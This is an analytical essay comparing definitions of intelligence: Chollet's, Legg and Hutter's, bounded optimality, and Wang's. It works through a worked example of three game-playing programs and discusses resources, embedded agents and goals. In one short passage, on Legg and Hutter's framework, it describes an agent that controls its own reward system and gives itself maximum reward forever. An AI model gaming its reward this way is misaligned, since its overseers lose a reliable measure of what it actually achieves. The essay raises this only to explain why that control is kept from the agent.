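Misleading knowledge can also be hard to tell from useful knowledge. When the Foundation studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, it found that the models often mistook new games for old ones. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted moves as a result. This kind of knowledge isn't relevant to the solution, so it adds nothing to *P* in the formula and can only show up as extra experience.

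Many people will still find it odd to give no credit for knowledge. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that skill-acquisition efficiency captures the whole intuitive notion of intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet is unlikely to disagree, since he offers his definition as a guide for research, not as the only correct one.

The formula rates a doctor who has learnt enough medicine to stop being surprised more favourably than Wang's definition does. It measures how efficiently doctors learnt, starting from what they knew at the beginning, so their expertise doesn't lower their score. Crosby and Shevlin's bee does worse because, to the extent that its methods of navigation are innate, they count as priors and the bee gets little credit for using them.

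It is fairly clear when a doctor or a bee began learning, but a language model's learning could be counted from the start of training or from its first move in a new game. Suppose the model needs 10 units of experience in training to acquire half of a solution, and 0.5 units in the game to acquire the rest. *P* + *E* is at least 10.5 if we count from the start of training, but only 1 if we count from the first move, because the earlier learning then becomes a prior of 0.5. Priors can't exceed 1 but experience can, so starting the count later hides how inefficiently the model learned what it knew before the game. ARC-AGI-3 starts at the first move for both people and models, so it doesn't count a person's childhood or a model's training.

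## The same three programs ranked under each definition

Suppose three programs play three board games. Games A and B each count for 40% of a program's overall score, and game C counts for 20%. The programmers had never heard of C when they wrote the programs.

Lookup has a stored move for every position in A and B but nothing for C. Search has been given a simulator for each game, including C, and uses it to try every possible line of play before it moves. Learner already plays A and B fairly well and learns C from ten practice games.

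| Program | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C | Units of computation per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| Search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Search, stopped early | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Learner | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 after practice | 10 |

### Success, deadlines and costs

Simple arithmetic ranks the programs under several of the definitions.

| Standard | Lookup | Search | Learner | Winner |
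|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.78 | Search |
| Success within 100 units per game | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.78 | Learner |
| Success per unit | 0.76 | 0.001 | 0.078 | Lookup |
| Success minus 0.0001 per unit | 0.760 | 0.900 | 0.779 | Search |
| Success minus 0.001 per unit | 0.759 | 0 | 0.770 | Learner |
| Success minus 0.01 per unit | 0.75 | −9 | 0.68 | Lookup |

When we subtract a penalty for each unit of computation, Search ranks first if the penalty is below about 0.00022, Learner ranks first from there to about 0.0022, and Lookup ranks first above that. Kurzweil's "optimal use of limited resources" could mean the definition in any of the last five rows, so each program is the most intelligent of the three under some reading of it.

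Universal intelligence ranks the programs as in the first row because it measures only success. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent could earn a high score with a huge table of precomputed answers. If Lookup had equally good moves for C, its score would rise to 0.95 and it would easily beat Learner without having learnt anything.

Search comes first or last by a wide margin, depending on the definition, but Lookup and Learner are only 0.02 apart on success, so small details such as the weight of C can reverse their order. Universal intelligence halves a task's weight for each extra bit in its description, so weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 imply that C takes one bit more to describe than A or B. If it took two bits more, Lookup would lead Learner by 0.84 to 0.79. Legg and Hutter's *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests that a tester who wants to reflect knowledge of the world could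 measure complexity relative to background knowledge, such as Wikipedia. If Wikipedia had an article on a game much like C, C's description would be shorter, and that alone could put Learner back in front.

The ranking also depends on whether practice counts. Universal intelligence includes the reward an agent earns while it is still learning, which is why Legg and Hutter say it tests how efficiently an agent uses data, though not how efficiently it uses computation. If Learner scores nothing in its ten practice games and plays C fewer than 70 times in all, including practice, its average falls below Lookup's.

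### The best program for which machine?

Bounded optimality compares each program with the best program its machine could run, so strictly speaking it doesn't rank the three. On a machine that allows 1,000 units per game, Search is bounded optimal because it scores 1, the highest possible score.

On a machine that allows only 100 units, Learner beats the other two, but that doesn't make it bounded optimal. If the machine has enough memory, it could run a fourth program that uses Lookup's stored moves for A and B and Learner's method for C. It would score 0.90, so neither Lookup nor Learner would be the best program for the machine. To call the fourth program bounded optimal, someone would have to show that no other program does better on that machine.

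Search might even pass a weaker test, which Russell and Subramanian call asymptotic bounded optimality. Under this test, a program may use a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. A machine ten times as fast would let Search finish within the time limit and win every game. However, the same factor would have to be enough for harder games too, and exhaustive search usually needs far more computation as games get harder.

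"Success per unit" can also be calculated in two ways, which rank the combined program differently against Lookup. The combined program uses an average of 2.8 units per game, and dividing its overall score by that average gives 0.32, well below Lookup's 0.76. Goertzel's formula divides each game's score by the units used in that game before adding the results, which gives the combined program 0.774, just ahead of Lookup.

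### How much of its knowledge does each program use?

Newell defines intelligence as how fully a system uses what it knows. In the 1989 chapter on Soar, Rosenbloom and colleagues apply this only to tasks within a system's scope, so Lookup's failure at C reduces its generality but not its intelligence. Some of its stored moves for A and B are bad, but Lookup has no information it could use to identify them. It uses everything it knows, so it is perfectly intelligent by this definition.

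Search is also perfectly intelligent with 1,000 units, because it finds every consequence of the rules in its simulator. With only 100 units, it has the same rules but misses most of their consequences, like the chess player who overlooked a mate in two.

This assumes that the simulator is part of what Search knows. Newell also lets an observer treat it as a tool, like a spare chessboard on which a player tries out moves. In that case, if Search is stopped early, it hasn't failed to use its knowledge, because it never acquired what more time with the tool would have provided.

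Learner is hard to rank for a different reason. We can't tell from its score of 0.7 on C whether it made full use of its ten practice games. If 0.7 is the best score anyone could achieve on that evidence, Learner is perfectly intelligent too. But if a careful analysis of those games would have supported a score of 0.9, Learner has left some of its knowledge unused.

### Which programs adapt?

Under Wang's definition, Lookup and Search have no intelligence because their abilities never change. Stopping Search early would leave it with insufficient resources, but it still wouldn't qualify, because Wang holds that a system that does nothing about an insufficiency is in effect denying that the insufficiency exists. Learner is the only candidate, and it would remain so even if its practice had done no good, as long as it had adjusted to its experience.

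We can't tell whether Learner meets all of Wang's definition, which requires a system to accept new tasks at any moment. Learner may be able to learn only board games, one at a time, while it has no other task. Xu would still call Learner intelligent, at least while it was learning, because Xu's definition allows a system to learn a single prescribed problem.

### Does the simulator count as built-in knowledge?

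Skill-acquisition efficiency gives Lookup no credit for A and B, because its programmers built in the solutions, and none for C, which it can't play. Learner earns credit for C if the tester sets the threshold for solving the game at 0.7 or lower. We can't calculate its credit for A and B, since we don't know how much experience it needed to learn them.

Search's result depends on when it received the simulator. Suppose the shortest program that solves C is 100 bits long, with 10 for the search routine and 90 for the simulator. This is plausible because the formula ignores computation, so the shortest solution may well be an exhaustive search. If Search has the simulator from the start, its priors are 1 and the generalization difficulty is 0, so it gets no credit.

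If the tester instead provides the simulator as training material, Search starts with priors of 0.1 and gains 0.9 units of experience. The generalization difficulty could be as high as 0.9, which would make Search's contribution 0.9. The faster learner in the earlier example of Chollet's formula contributed 0.25, so it ranks above Search in the first case and below it in the second, although Search runs the same program in both.

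Chollet's account of training supports the first treatment, because whatever a system contains before training counts as built in. His advice on testing would rule Search out, because he says testers shouldn't use a test of human-like intelligence on systems that start with more knowledge than the test assumes.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) argues that, under Chollet's definition, a more intelligent system must be more generally intelligent. Rosenbloom and colleagues treat intelligence and generality as separate, so Lookup can be perfectly intelligent by their definition even though it has no intelligence under Chollet's.

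### What each definition takes into account

The definitions also differ over factors that the three programs don't test. In the table below, "required" means the definition always includes the factor. "Allowed" means someone applying the definition can include it, for example by choosing suitable tasks or a suitable utility function. "Omitted" means the definition leaves it out.

| Factor | Knowledge level | Universal intelligence | Bounded optimality | Resource rationality | Insufficient knowledge and resources | Skill-acquisition efficiency |
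|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Required | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Required | Required |
| Breadth of tasks | Omitted | Required | Allowed | Allowed | Required | Required |
| Deadlines | Omitted | Omitted | Allowed | Allowed | Required | Omitted |
| Computation | Omitted | Omitted | Required | Required | Required | Omitted |
| Experience | Allowed | Required | Allowed | Allowed | Required | Required |
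| Changing environments | Allowed | Required | Allowed | Allowed | Required | Allowed |
| Open goals | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Required | Allowed |
| Conflicting goals | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, universal intelligence could count as requiring open goals, since some environments change what they reward partway through, but the agent's formal goal of collecting reward never changes.

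Wang's definition requires seven of the eight factors, which helps explain why it has no formula, because someone would have to decide how to measure all seven and weigh them against each other. None of the definitions requires an agent to handle conflicting goals, and most can account for such goals only after someone has combined them into a single score.

Bounded optimality and resource rationality have identical entries, as we might expect because Lieder and Griffiths derived one from the other. The best program can still differ between them. Search is bounded optimal on a machine that allows 1,000 units per game, but if each unit used subtracts 0.001 from the score, Learner does better on the same machine.

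### Legg and Hutter's comparison of tests

In 2007, Legg and Hutter rated universal intelligence alongside ten other tests and definitions. They wanted a measure to be valid, informative, formal, objective, fully defined, practical to use and free of human-centred assumptions. They also wanted it to cover everything from very low to superhuman intelligence, apply to anything from a fly to an algorithm, take learning into account, avoid bias towards any culture or species, and not need revising as technology changes.

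None of these 12 properties concerns the computation an agent uses, not even "practical", which refers to how quickly and easily a tester can get a result. A measure could therefore have all 12 and still give Search the same score as a program that won every game with a single unit of computation.

The requirement to take learning into account better separates Lookup from Learner. Legg and Hutter apply it to the C-Test, in which the test-taker fills in missing letters in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), with each sequence graded by a formal measure of complexity. They admire the test's precision but object that the test-taker never has to interact with an environment. They have a related worry about Psychometric AI, which defines an agent as intelligent if it excels at all established tests of human intelligence. A collection of specialized programs could do well on those tests,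 much as Lookup does on A and B.

The Turing Ratio would rate systems by their performance across many tasks and games. Legg and Hutter marked seven of its properties "unknown", largely because its proposers hadn't settled which tasks to use. Legg and Hutter admit that some of their ratings are debatable. Their list of properties also favours their own definition, since it includes the breadth and formality that they designed universal intelligence to have.

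*The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) applies the same properties to other tests of general intelligence. It objects that a test built around a single task can't show whether an agent would adapt to unforeseen environments. For example, a test on game A alone would rank Lookup above Learner, by 0.95 to 0.8, but wouldn't show how they perform in C.

### Chen's review and proposal

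Chen (2026) judges six definitions of intelligence by Carnap's four requirements, which Wang had already applied to intelligence. Chen is looking for a definition that allows a fair comparison between people and AI agents.

| Intelligence as | Main strength, according to Chen | Main weakness, according to Chen |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Useful in research on people | Too narrow, and poor at predicting what an AI agent can do elsewhere |
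| Solving complex problems | Simple and close to how AI researchers measure progress | "Complex" means different things for different agents |
| Maximizing reward | Simple | People and machines don't value the same rewards |
| Adapting to the environment | Widely accepted | So broad that it includes bacteria |
| Learning efficiently | Directs attention to how a system learns | Children may count as more intelligent than adults |
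| Predicting accurately | Simple and easy to test | Includes weather-forecasting systems |

Chen groups Legg and Hutter's definition with Wang's under adaptation because both concern an agent's relationship with its environment. This grouping hides a large difference, since Search is the most intelligent of the three programs by Legg and Hutter's definition but has no intelligence by Wang's. The objection about bacteria also leaves out part of Wang's position, which excludes adaptation by evolution.

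Chen's account of learning efficiency is less reliable. Chen says Chollet assumes unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet's formula penalizes a system for needing more data. Chen's point that learners improve at different rates is more convincing. One student may learn 90% of a subject quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and finishes fast. Chollet's threshold allows them to be compared, but the winner may depend on where the tester sets it.

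After reviewing the six, Chen proposes a seventh, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The requirement to benefit covers cases where two people both foresee rain but only one takes an umbrella. Chen divides prediction into a slow kind, which simulates possible futures and revises them, and a fast kind, which recognizes patterns, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. Chen thinks current AI agents lack the slow kind, but that is hard to reconcile with agents that have worked out unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people need.

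Chen suggests testing the definition in simulated worlds where people and machines get the same information. A laundry robot, for example, would have to say when to hang out the washing and when to bring it in, and the tester would check its forecasts and how wet the clothes were at the end.

We could test the three programs in the same way, by asking each to forecast the result of a game and then letting it play. With enough time, Search would forecast perfectly and win every game, so it would come first. The other two are harder to rank, because Chen gives no rule for combining accuracy with benefit. If Learner forecast the results of A and B better than Lookup but won fewer of the games, we couldn't use the definition to decide which was more intelligent.

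## Whether the resources used should count

Search is the most intelligent of the three programs if only success counts, but the least intelligent if it must finish within 100 units of computation. Legg and Hutter would still rank it first because their definition ignores resources. Wang argues that resources should count, and quotes their argument for ignoring them.

### The case for ignoring resources

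Some definitions of intelligence mention limits, such as Kurzweil's "limited resources" and Wang's "insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter call such a clause "either superfluous, or wrong".

If every possible agent has limited computing power, as seems to be the case, a definition of intelligence needn't mention that limit, just as a definition of a fast runner needn't mention gravity. Legg and Hutter suggest that the clauses about limited resources in the definitions by Kurzweil, by Newell and Simon, and by Poole and colleagues may all be superfluous for this reason.

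But perhaps the limits aren't fundamental, and someone will discover a vastly more powerful way to compute. Machines built on the discovery might solve almost any problem we gave them, and it would be odd to call them unintelligent just because they weren't short of resources. Legg and Hutter make a similar objection to a test by W. D. Smith, which uses only problems that a computer can solve in a time that doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. They say that if a breakthrough let agents solve some harder problems too, those agents would surely be more intelligent.

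They also give the example of a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human. We wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is much smaller.

Legg and Hutter consider it a key goal of AI to find the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation. On this view, efficiency is calculated after intelligence is measured. Their measure already rewards fast learning, and the change they suggest to make it computable would penalize slow environments rather than slow agents.

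### Limits that all agents have in different amounts

If every agent has limited resources, a clause that only requires an agent to have such limits is superfluous. But a clause can also measure how well an agent does with the resources it has, which varies between agents.

*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models an agent as a small machine simulated inside a larger environment, and proves that the number of its possible internal states limits its memory and computing capacity. No such agent can avoid this limit, but the limit differs between agents. An agent with 20 bits of internal state has about a million possible states, while one with 10 bits has 1,024.

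Wang explains that many definitions leave out limits on time and knowledge because a definition mentions only what distinguishes the things people want to compare. Psychologists compare people, who all have too little time and knowledge, so they can take the shortage for granted. Wang thinks a definition has to mention it once the comparison includes computers, because a designer can restrict a computer to problems for which it has enough of both.

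The objection that a resource clause is wrong is stronger, but it applies mainly to definitions like Wang's that require scarcity. Wang would have to say that a machine with enough knowledge and computing power for every problem wasn't intelligent, as with Crosby and Shevlin's expert. A definition that measures success before a deadline doesn't have this consequence, because a far more powerful computer would help an agent meet its deadlines and so score higher.

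The rat is also a problem for only some definitions. A human brain weighs roughly 700 times as much as a rat's, so if we divided ability by brain mass, a rat that performed as well as a human would be about 700 times as intelligent. That absurd result is a good reason not to define intelligence as a ratio. A definition that sets a deadline instead would rate the two equally if they worked equally fast. Bounded optimality doesn't compare them, because it measures each against the best its own brain could do.

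Legg and Hutter say that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. This is true of brain mass but less clearly true of time. If two students get full marks on a test, one in 20 minutes and the other in three hours, many teachers would guess that the faster one is brighter.

### Exhaustive search and Block's machine

Wang appeals to similar intuitions. Besides his point about exhaustive search, which he says is basically what AIXI does, he notes that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied. The time limits are fairly weak evidence, because examiners may set them only for convenience.

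In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes the Turing test with a giant lookup table. The table contains a sensible reply for every way the conversation could have gone so far, which the machine looks up and prints. If the judge could choose from 1,000 remarks at each turn, the table would need 10³⁰ entries for the tenth reply alone. Nobody could build such a machine, but it is logically possible, and Block thinks it would have no real intelligence. If so, conversation alone can't prove that a machine is intelligent.

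Legg and Hutter accept that the same objection applies to their measure, but say they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. They take the same view of understanding and consciousness, which matter to their measure only if they affect performance.

One might object to the size of the table that Block's machine uses to look up its answers. David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed that passing the Turing test should also require a compressed representation of the subject. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of six-digit numbers has about 800 billion entries, while the method taught in schools fits on a page. Their requirement is in effect a limit on memory. A definition that relies on resource limits to exclude both Block's machine and exhaustive search would need to limit time as well.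 Block's machine might meet a time limit because looking up an answer can be quick, and exhaustive search might meet a memory limit because it can check one possibility at a time without storing the others.

But the problem with the table may be that somebody else worked out its answers, not that it is so large. A machine with stored answers to only three questions uses hardly any memory, yet it seems no more intelligent than Block's, and somebody else worked out its answers too. If the real objection is to where the answers came from, we should ask how the machine got its abilities, as Chollet does, and limiting its resources won't help much.

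### Adding a clock

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns, so the environment does not change while the agent thinks. An agent that takes a century over each move scores as well as one that makes the same moves instantly. This is fine for chess without a clock, but a driver who needs a minute to decide whether to brake will crash. A deadline corrects this without penalizing thinking time itself, because an agent that finishes in time gets the same score however long it took.

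Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, question whether a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same result. They add that ignoring time makes intelligent systems seem easier to build than they are, since exhaustive search would then be good enough. Against this, they note that psychologists usually distinguish tests of speed from tests of potential and count intelligence tests among the latter, because many hard problems seem to be beyond a dull person however long they have. They grant that this is probably true, but doubt that speed and intelligence are independent. A system that quickly finds a reasonable action and improves it when given more time seems more adaptable than one that offers nothing until late.

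They designed an "anytime" test, which the tester can stop at any moment and which becomes more accurate the longer it runs.

1. The agent gets a very simple environment for one microsecond. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and random play earns 0 on average.
2. The test records the agent's average reward and moves on to a new environment, which lasts half as long again.
3. If the agent did well, the next environment is more complex, and if it did badly, the next one is simpler. An average reward of 0.4, for example, raises the complexity level by 20%.
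4. The final score is the average over all the environments so far.

Averaging would let a fast agent cheat by acting at random until it was ahead and then doing nothing. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore propose ignoring some of the rewards of an agent that stops early. If it makes ten moves and the last one comes halfway through the time allowed, only the first five count. An agent that stops after a single lucky move gets no credit.

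An agent's speed can greatly affect its score. Suppose a person scores nothing in environments that last less than a second and averages 0.6 in longer ones, while a fast program averages 0.6 in all of them. The test gets through 50 environments in about 21 minutes, and 35 of these last less than a second. The program scores 0.6 and the person scores 0.18. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe are right that speed matters less the longer the test goes on, but the effect fades very slowly because each environment takes so much longer than the one before. After 20 hours, the person's score would still be only 0.25.

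If the test began with environments lasting a few seconds, the person would also score 0.6. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let testers change the starting time when they know something about the agent, and offer a version that counts moves instead of seconds. These are sensible options for a test, but they leave the tester to decide how much speed contributes to intelligence.

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tried a simplified version on 20 university staff and PhD students and on Q-learning. The player moved around a small network of cells with two other characters, Good and Evil, which followed repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones, but the player had to work out which was which. Each test had seven exercises and 350 moves in total. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, but the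 difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers didn't conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. They had given it an advantage by choosing its settings from 400 combinations tried on similar environments, but they still thought the test wasn't general enough. In particular, it gave players little chance to build on what they already knew or to use social skills.

This version ignored speed, so it provides no direct evidence on whether speed should count. But the researchers allowed about four seconds for each human move, and a computer can run a step of Q-learning in a tiny fraction of that. Counting speed would probably have put Q-learning well ahead, an even less believable result, so timing a test may make it more realistic but doesn't make up for a poor choice of tasks.

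### Agents that are part of their environment

A definition that times the agent still treats its computer as separate from the world it acts in. But real computers can lose power, and someone can upgrade them or tamper with their memory. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent that doesn't recognize this may take serious risks. They propose a definition in which the environment runs the agent's program along with everything else.

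They reach it in stages. They begin by combining universal intelligence with bounded optimality, so that the agent has a fixed number of computing steps per turn and a fixed amount of memory. They then place the agent's program and memory inside the environment, which can read and rewrite them. In the last stage they remove the agent's separate computer. In simplified notation, the value of an agent with history *h* is

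*V*(*h*) = Σ ρ(*s* | *h*) × [γ × *u*(*hs*) + *V*(*hs*)]

The sum runs over every state *s* that the agent could be in next, and ρ is the probability that the environment will produce that state. The utility of the history including *s* is *u*(*hs*), and γ is the weight given to that moment. The optimal agent is the starting program with the highest value among all programs up to a certain length.

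The formula has no separate terms for actions or percepts, because both are changes in the world. It also sets no deadline and no penalty for computation. The agent has as much computing power as its surroundings provide, and if it thinks too slowly, the world changes before it acts. It can also act to improve the computer it runs on.

Orseau and Ring give the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a patch of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a particular pattern in the patch, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may enter the patch and destroy the heart. An agent that takes too long to work out how to avoid a glider loses its heart, even though nobody set a time limit.

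This framework supports half of Legg and Hutter's argument. A definition doesn't need a resource clause if slow or wasteful thinking already reduces the agent's success. But this requires an environment that includes the agent's computer. Legg and Hutter's framework leaves the computer out of the environment, so without a resource clause, slow or wasteful thinking doesn't reduce success.

The new definition is hard to use. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the definition provides no way to calculate ρ, because it makes no assumptions about what the agent observes. Orseau and Ring admit that we know little about ρ, which describes the universe we live in. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found another difficulty, according to *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They consider the framework a better fit for the real world,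 but show that, in one logical model, an agent that reasons about future versions of itself can justify putting off an important task forever.

Michael Timothy Bennett objects more generally to judging software apart from hardware, in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024). What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, so Bennett argues that we can't make objective claims about the intelligence of software alone. He calls this mistake "computational dualism", by analogy with the view that mind and body are separate substances. This is a strong objection to giving a program one score for all possible machines. It matters less for ordinary comparisons, because we can run two chess programs on the same computer with the same time limit and see which plays better. Bounded optimality avoids much of the problem because it specifies the machine the program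 runs on.

### Does money make an agent more intelligent?

Few people would say that winning a billion dollars in a lottery makes someone more intelligent. But the money would help with most goals, in most countries, at any time in the past century, so it would seem to make the winner more intelligent if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

McCarthy avoids this problem by counting only the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The problem doesn't arise in Legg and Hutter's formula because an agent brings only its policy into each environment. Money is part of the environment, so a billionaire who enters the coin game has no more to spend than anybody else.

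But the formula treats computing power in the opposite way. A policy leaves out the computation behind it, so the agent in effect brings unlimited computing power into every environment. This distinction is odd because money can buy computing power. Suppose an AI agent spends $1,000 to rent a larger computer for an afternoon. Whether the agent has bought intelligence or only made good use of a tool depends on whether the computer counts as part of the agent or part of the environment.

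A tester could avoid deciding whether resources should count by giving every agent the same resources at the start, including money, and letting it spend them as it likes. Then an agent that thinks to rent a computer deserves credit for the idea. Exams work similarly when all students may bring the same model of calculator.

This doesn't exclude physical strength or charm, which people take with them wherever they go. Both help people achieve goals and seem to belong to the person as much as memory does. We still need something like McCarthy's word "computational" to exclude them. Orseau and Ring's framework doesn't provide a dividing line either, because the boundary between the agent and the environment may blur as soon as the two begin to interact, and Orseau and Ring leave open what an agent is.

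### What cost figures can settle

An AI model's score can depend on how much computation it uses. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on secret ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The model scored 75.7% within the Foundation's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

Legg and Hutter could say that o3 with a large computing budget is a different agent from o3 with a small one, because it follows a different policy, and that it is more intelligent. This is consistent, but it means that we can't say how intelligent o3 is without specifying a budget. Dividing the score by the computation used gives a much stranger result. The run with the small budget scored about 150 times as many points per unit of computation, but nobody would call it 150 times as intelligent.

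The cost of reaching a given test score has also fallen quickly. If a new model matches an older one's score at a tenth of the cost per task, they tie when only success counts, but the new one scores ten times as much per dollar.

Such cases show that a resource clause can change how systems compare, but they can't show that the clause belongs in a definition of intelligence. Two people could agree on the scores and the resources used, yet one may think the new model is more intelligent than the older one while the other thinks it is equally intelligent, just more efficient.

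Prices are also an imperfect measure of computation. They can fall because a program needs fewer calculations, because chips get cheaper, or because a company accepts a smaller profit. A tester comparing systems from different years would do better to limit the number of calculations.

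## Which goals count

Definitions of intelligence differ on whether the set of possible goals is fixed or open, whether a goal may change while the agent is pursuing it, and whether an agent may have conflicting goals. These are separate questions. In a taxi, for example, the set of goals is open if the driver will go to any address. The goal can change if the passenger may pick a new address on the way. The goals conflict if the passenger wants to go slowly but still catch a train.

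### One goal for every task

Legg and Hutter give every agent the single goal of collecting reward. They call this goal fixed in a narrow sense but flexible in a broad one, because anything can cause reward. They grant that an agent without a goal could be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say that nobody could observe or use its intelligence.

Legg and Hutter also concede that reward isn't really part of the environment. The pain of touching a hot stove, for example, arises in the person. A more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. The agent must not control this system, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

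Wang also wants intelligent systems to be open to any task, but in his framework somebody can tell the system what to do. Suppose a hotel guest asks the receptionist to find a vet for a parrot. Wang treats the request as a new task, while Legg and Hutter treat it as one more observation. In their framework, the receptionist has to learn that fulfilling such requests tends to bring reward, much as players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover each game's goal. If two guests ask for different things at once, the sizes of the rewards determine which request matters more for Legg and Hutter, whereas Wang leaves the system to work that out. In his course notes, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang criticizes the usual ways of representing goals in AI for treating a goal as certain, static and complete.

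### What success at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define an agent whose policy takes a goal and the history so far as inputs and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach some state immediately or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either repair a machine, which takes many steps in the right order, or find an engineer and report the fault.

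Two numbers describe how capable such an agent is: the maximum depth *n* of the goals it can handle, and its failure rate δ relative to the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best agent's. If the best possible robot would deal with the faulty machine 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must manage at least 72%. The agent is therefore not penalized for failing at impossible goals. But if it always fails at even one achievable goal up to that depth, its failure rate is 1, however well it does at the rest.

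Richens and colleagues prove that any agent with a failure rate below 1 on sufficiently deep goals must have learned a model of its environment, because an observer can extract the model from its choices. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, and the robot gets 100 pushes. It meets its goal if it first presses a red button and the door then opens more than 40 times, or if it first presses a blue button and the door then opens 40 times or fewer. A competent robot presses red. If we gradually raise the threshold from 40, the robot keeps pressing red until about 70 and then switches to blue, which reveals how often it expects the door to open.

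If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the error in the extracted probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

When *P* is 0.5, an agent that always does as well as the best possible agent on goals of depth 51 has an error of at most 0.1. At depth 5,001, the limit falls to 0.01, or 0.014 for an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one. Even an agent that often fails therefore needs an accurate model to do this well on long goals. Rare events are an exception. If *P* is 0.001, the error at depth 51 can be 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent may know very little about that event.

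Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The extracted models still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The researchers also proved that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the next step.

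This result narrows the gap between definitions that count success and definitions that count knowledge, because an agent can't succeed at enough long goals without knowing how its world works. But the proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of an environment whose rules never change. It also shows only that the policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would contain the model too, so the theorem gives no reason to rank a thinking agent above Block's machine. The agent also receives one goal at a time and either meets it or doesn't, so it never has to trade one goal off against another.

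### Goals that nobody set

Other researchers study systems that keep producing new things without anyone setting them a task. In *Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if its output remains both novel and learnable to an observer. The output is novel if the observer keeps finding later products harder to predict, and learnable if studying more of the earlier products makes the later ones easier to predict. Random static isn't learnable, because watching it for longer doesn't make it easier to predict. A clock is easy to learn but soon stops being novel. Science has arguably been both novel and learnable for centuries.

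This definition doesn't mention goals, so it can cover a system that invents its own. It depends on the observer instead, since a beginner may keep learning from a chess program's games long after a stronger program has nothing left to learn from them. It measures what a system produces and not how well it achieves anything, so it complements a goal-based definition of intelligence but can't replace one.

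*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats open-ended evolution as goal-directed behaviour of a different kind from pursuing an objective. In the standard picture of evolution, a bacterium has many instrumental goals during its lifetime, such as moving towards useful chemicals and regulating its acidity. These serve a terminal goal that operates across generations.

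A system's goals can also change during its lifetime. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* divides them into original goals, which are innate or given to the system, and derivative goals, which the system adopts as means to other goals. A derivative goal can outlast its purpose, as when someone takes up running to lose weight and still runs every morning years after losing it. Wang calls this "goal alienation" and thinks it is inevitable in an intelligent system, which has too little memory to keep track of why it adopted every goal and too little knowledge to be sure that a goal serves its original purpose. Wang argues that a system that could adopt only goals it had proved consistent with its original ones would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer.

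He makes a good case that some drift is unavoidable, but he goes too far in concluding that banning it would ban intelligence. A system could spend part of its effort checking its most important goals against the original ones and still adopt minor goals freely.

### Too little time and inconsistent preferences

Suppose that at 10 o'clock an office assistant has a report due at noon that needs 100 minutes of work. Ten messages will arrive before then, and each needs an answer within a minute. Answering takes one minute, and finding its place in the report again takes two more. Doing everything would take 130 minutes, but the assistant has only 120. It can finish the report and answer six messages, or answer all ten and miss the deadline.

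Wanting to do both is reasonable, and an assistant that never lost its place would finish everything in 110 minutes. This slower assistant can still choose between them by valuing both on a single utility scale. If each message is worth 1, it should finish the report if the report is worth more than 4, and answer all the messages if the report is worth less.

More time doesn't help an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C. A trader offers it B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar, then C for A and a dollar. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with C again, but $3 poorer. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump, because the trader can repeat it until the agent has no money left.

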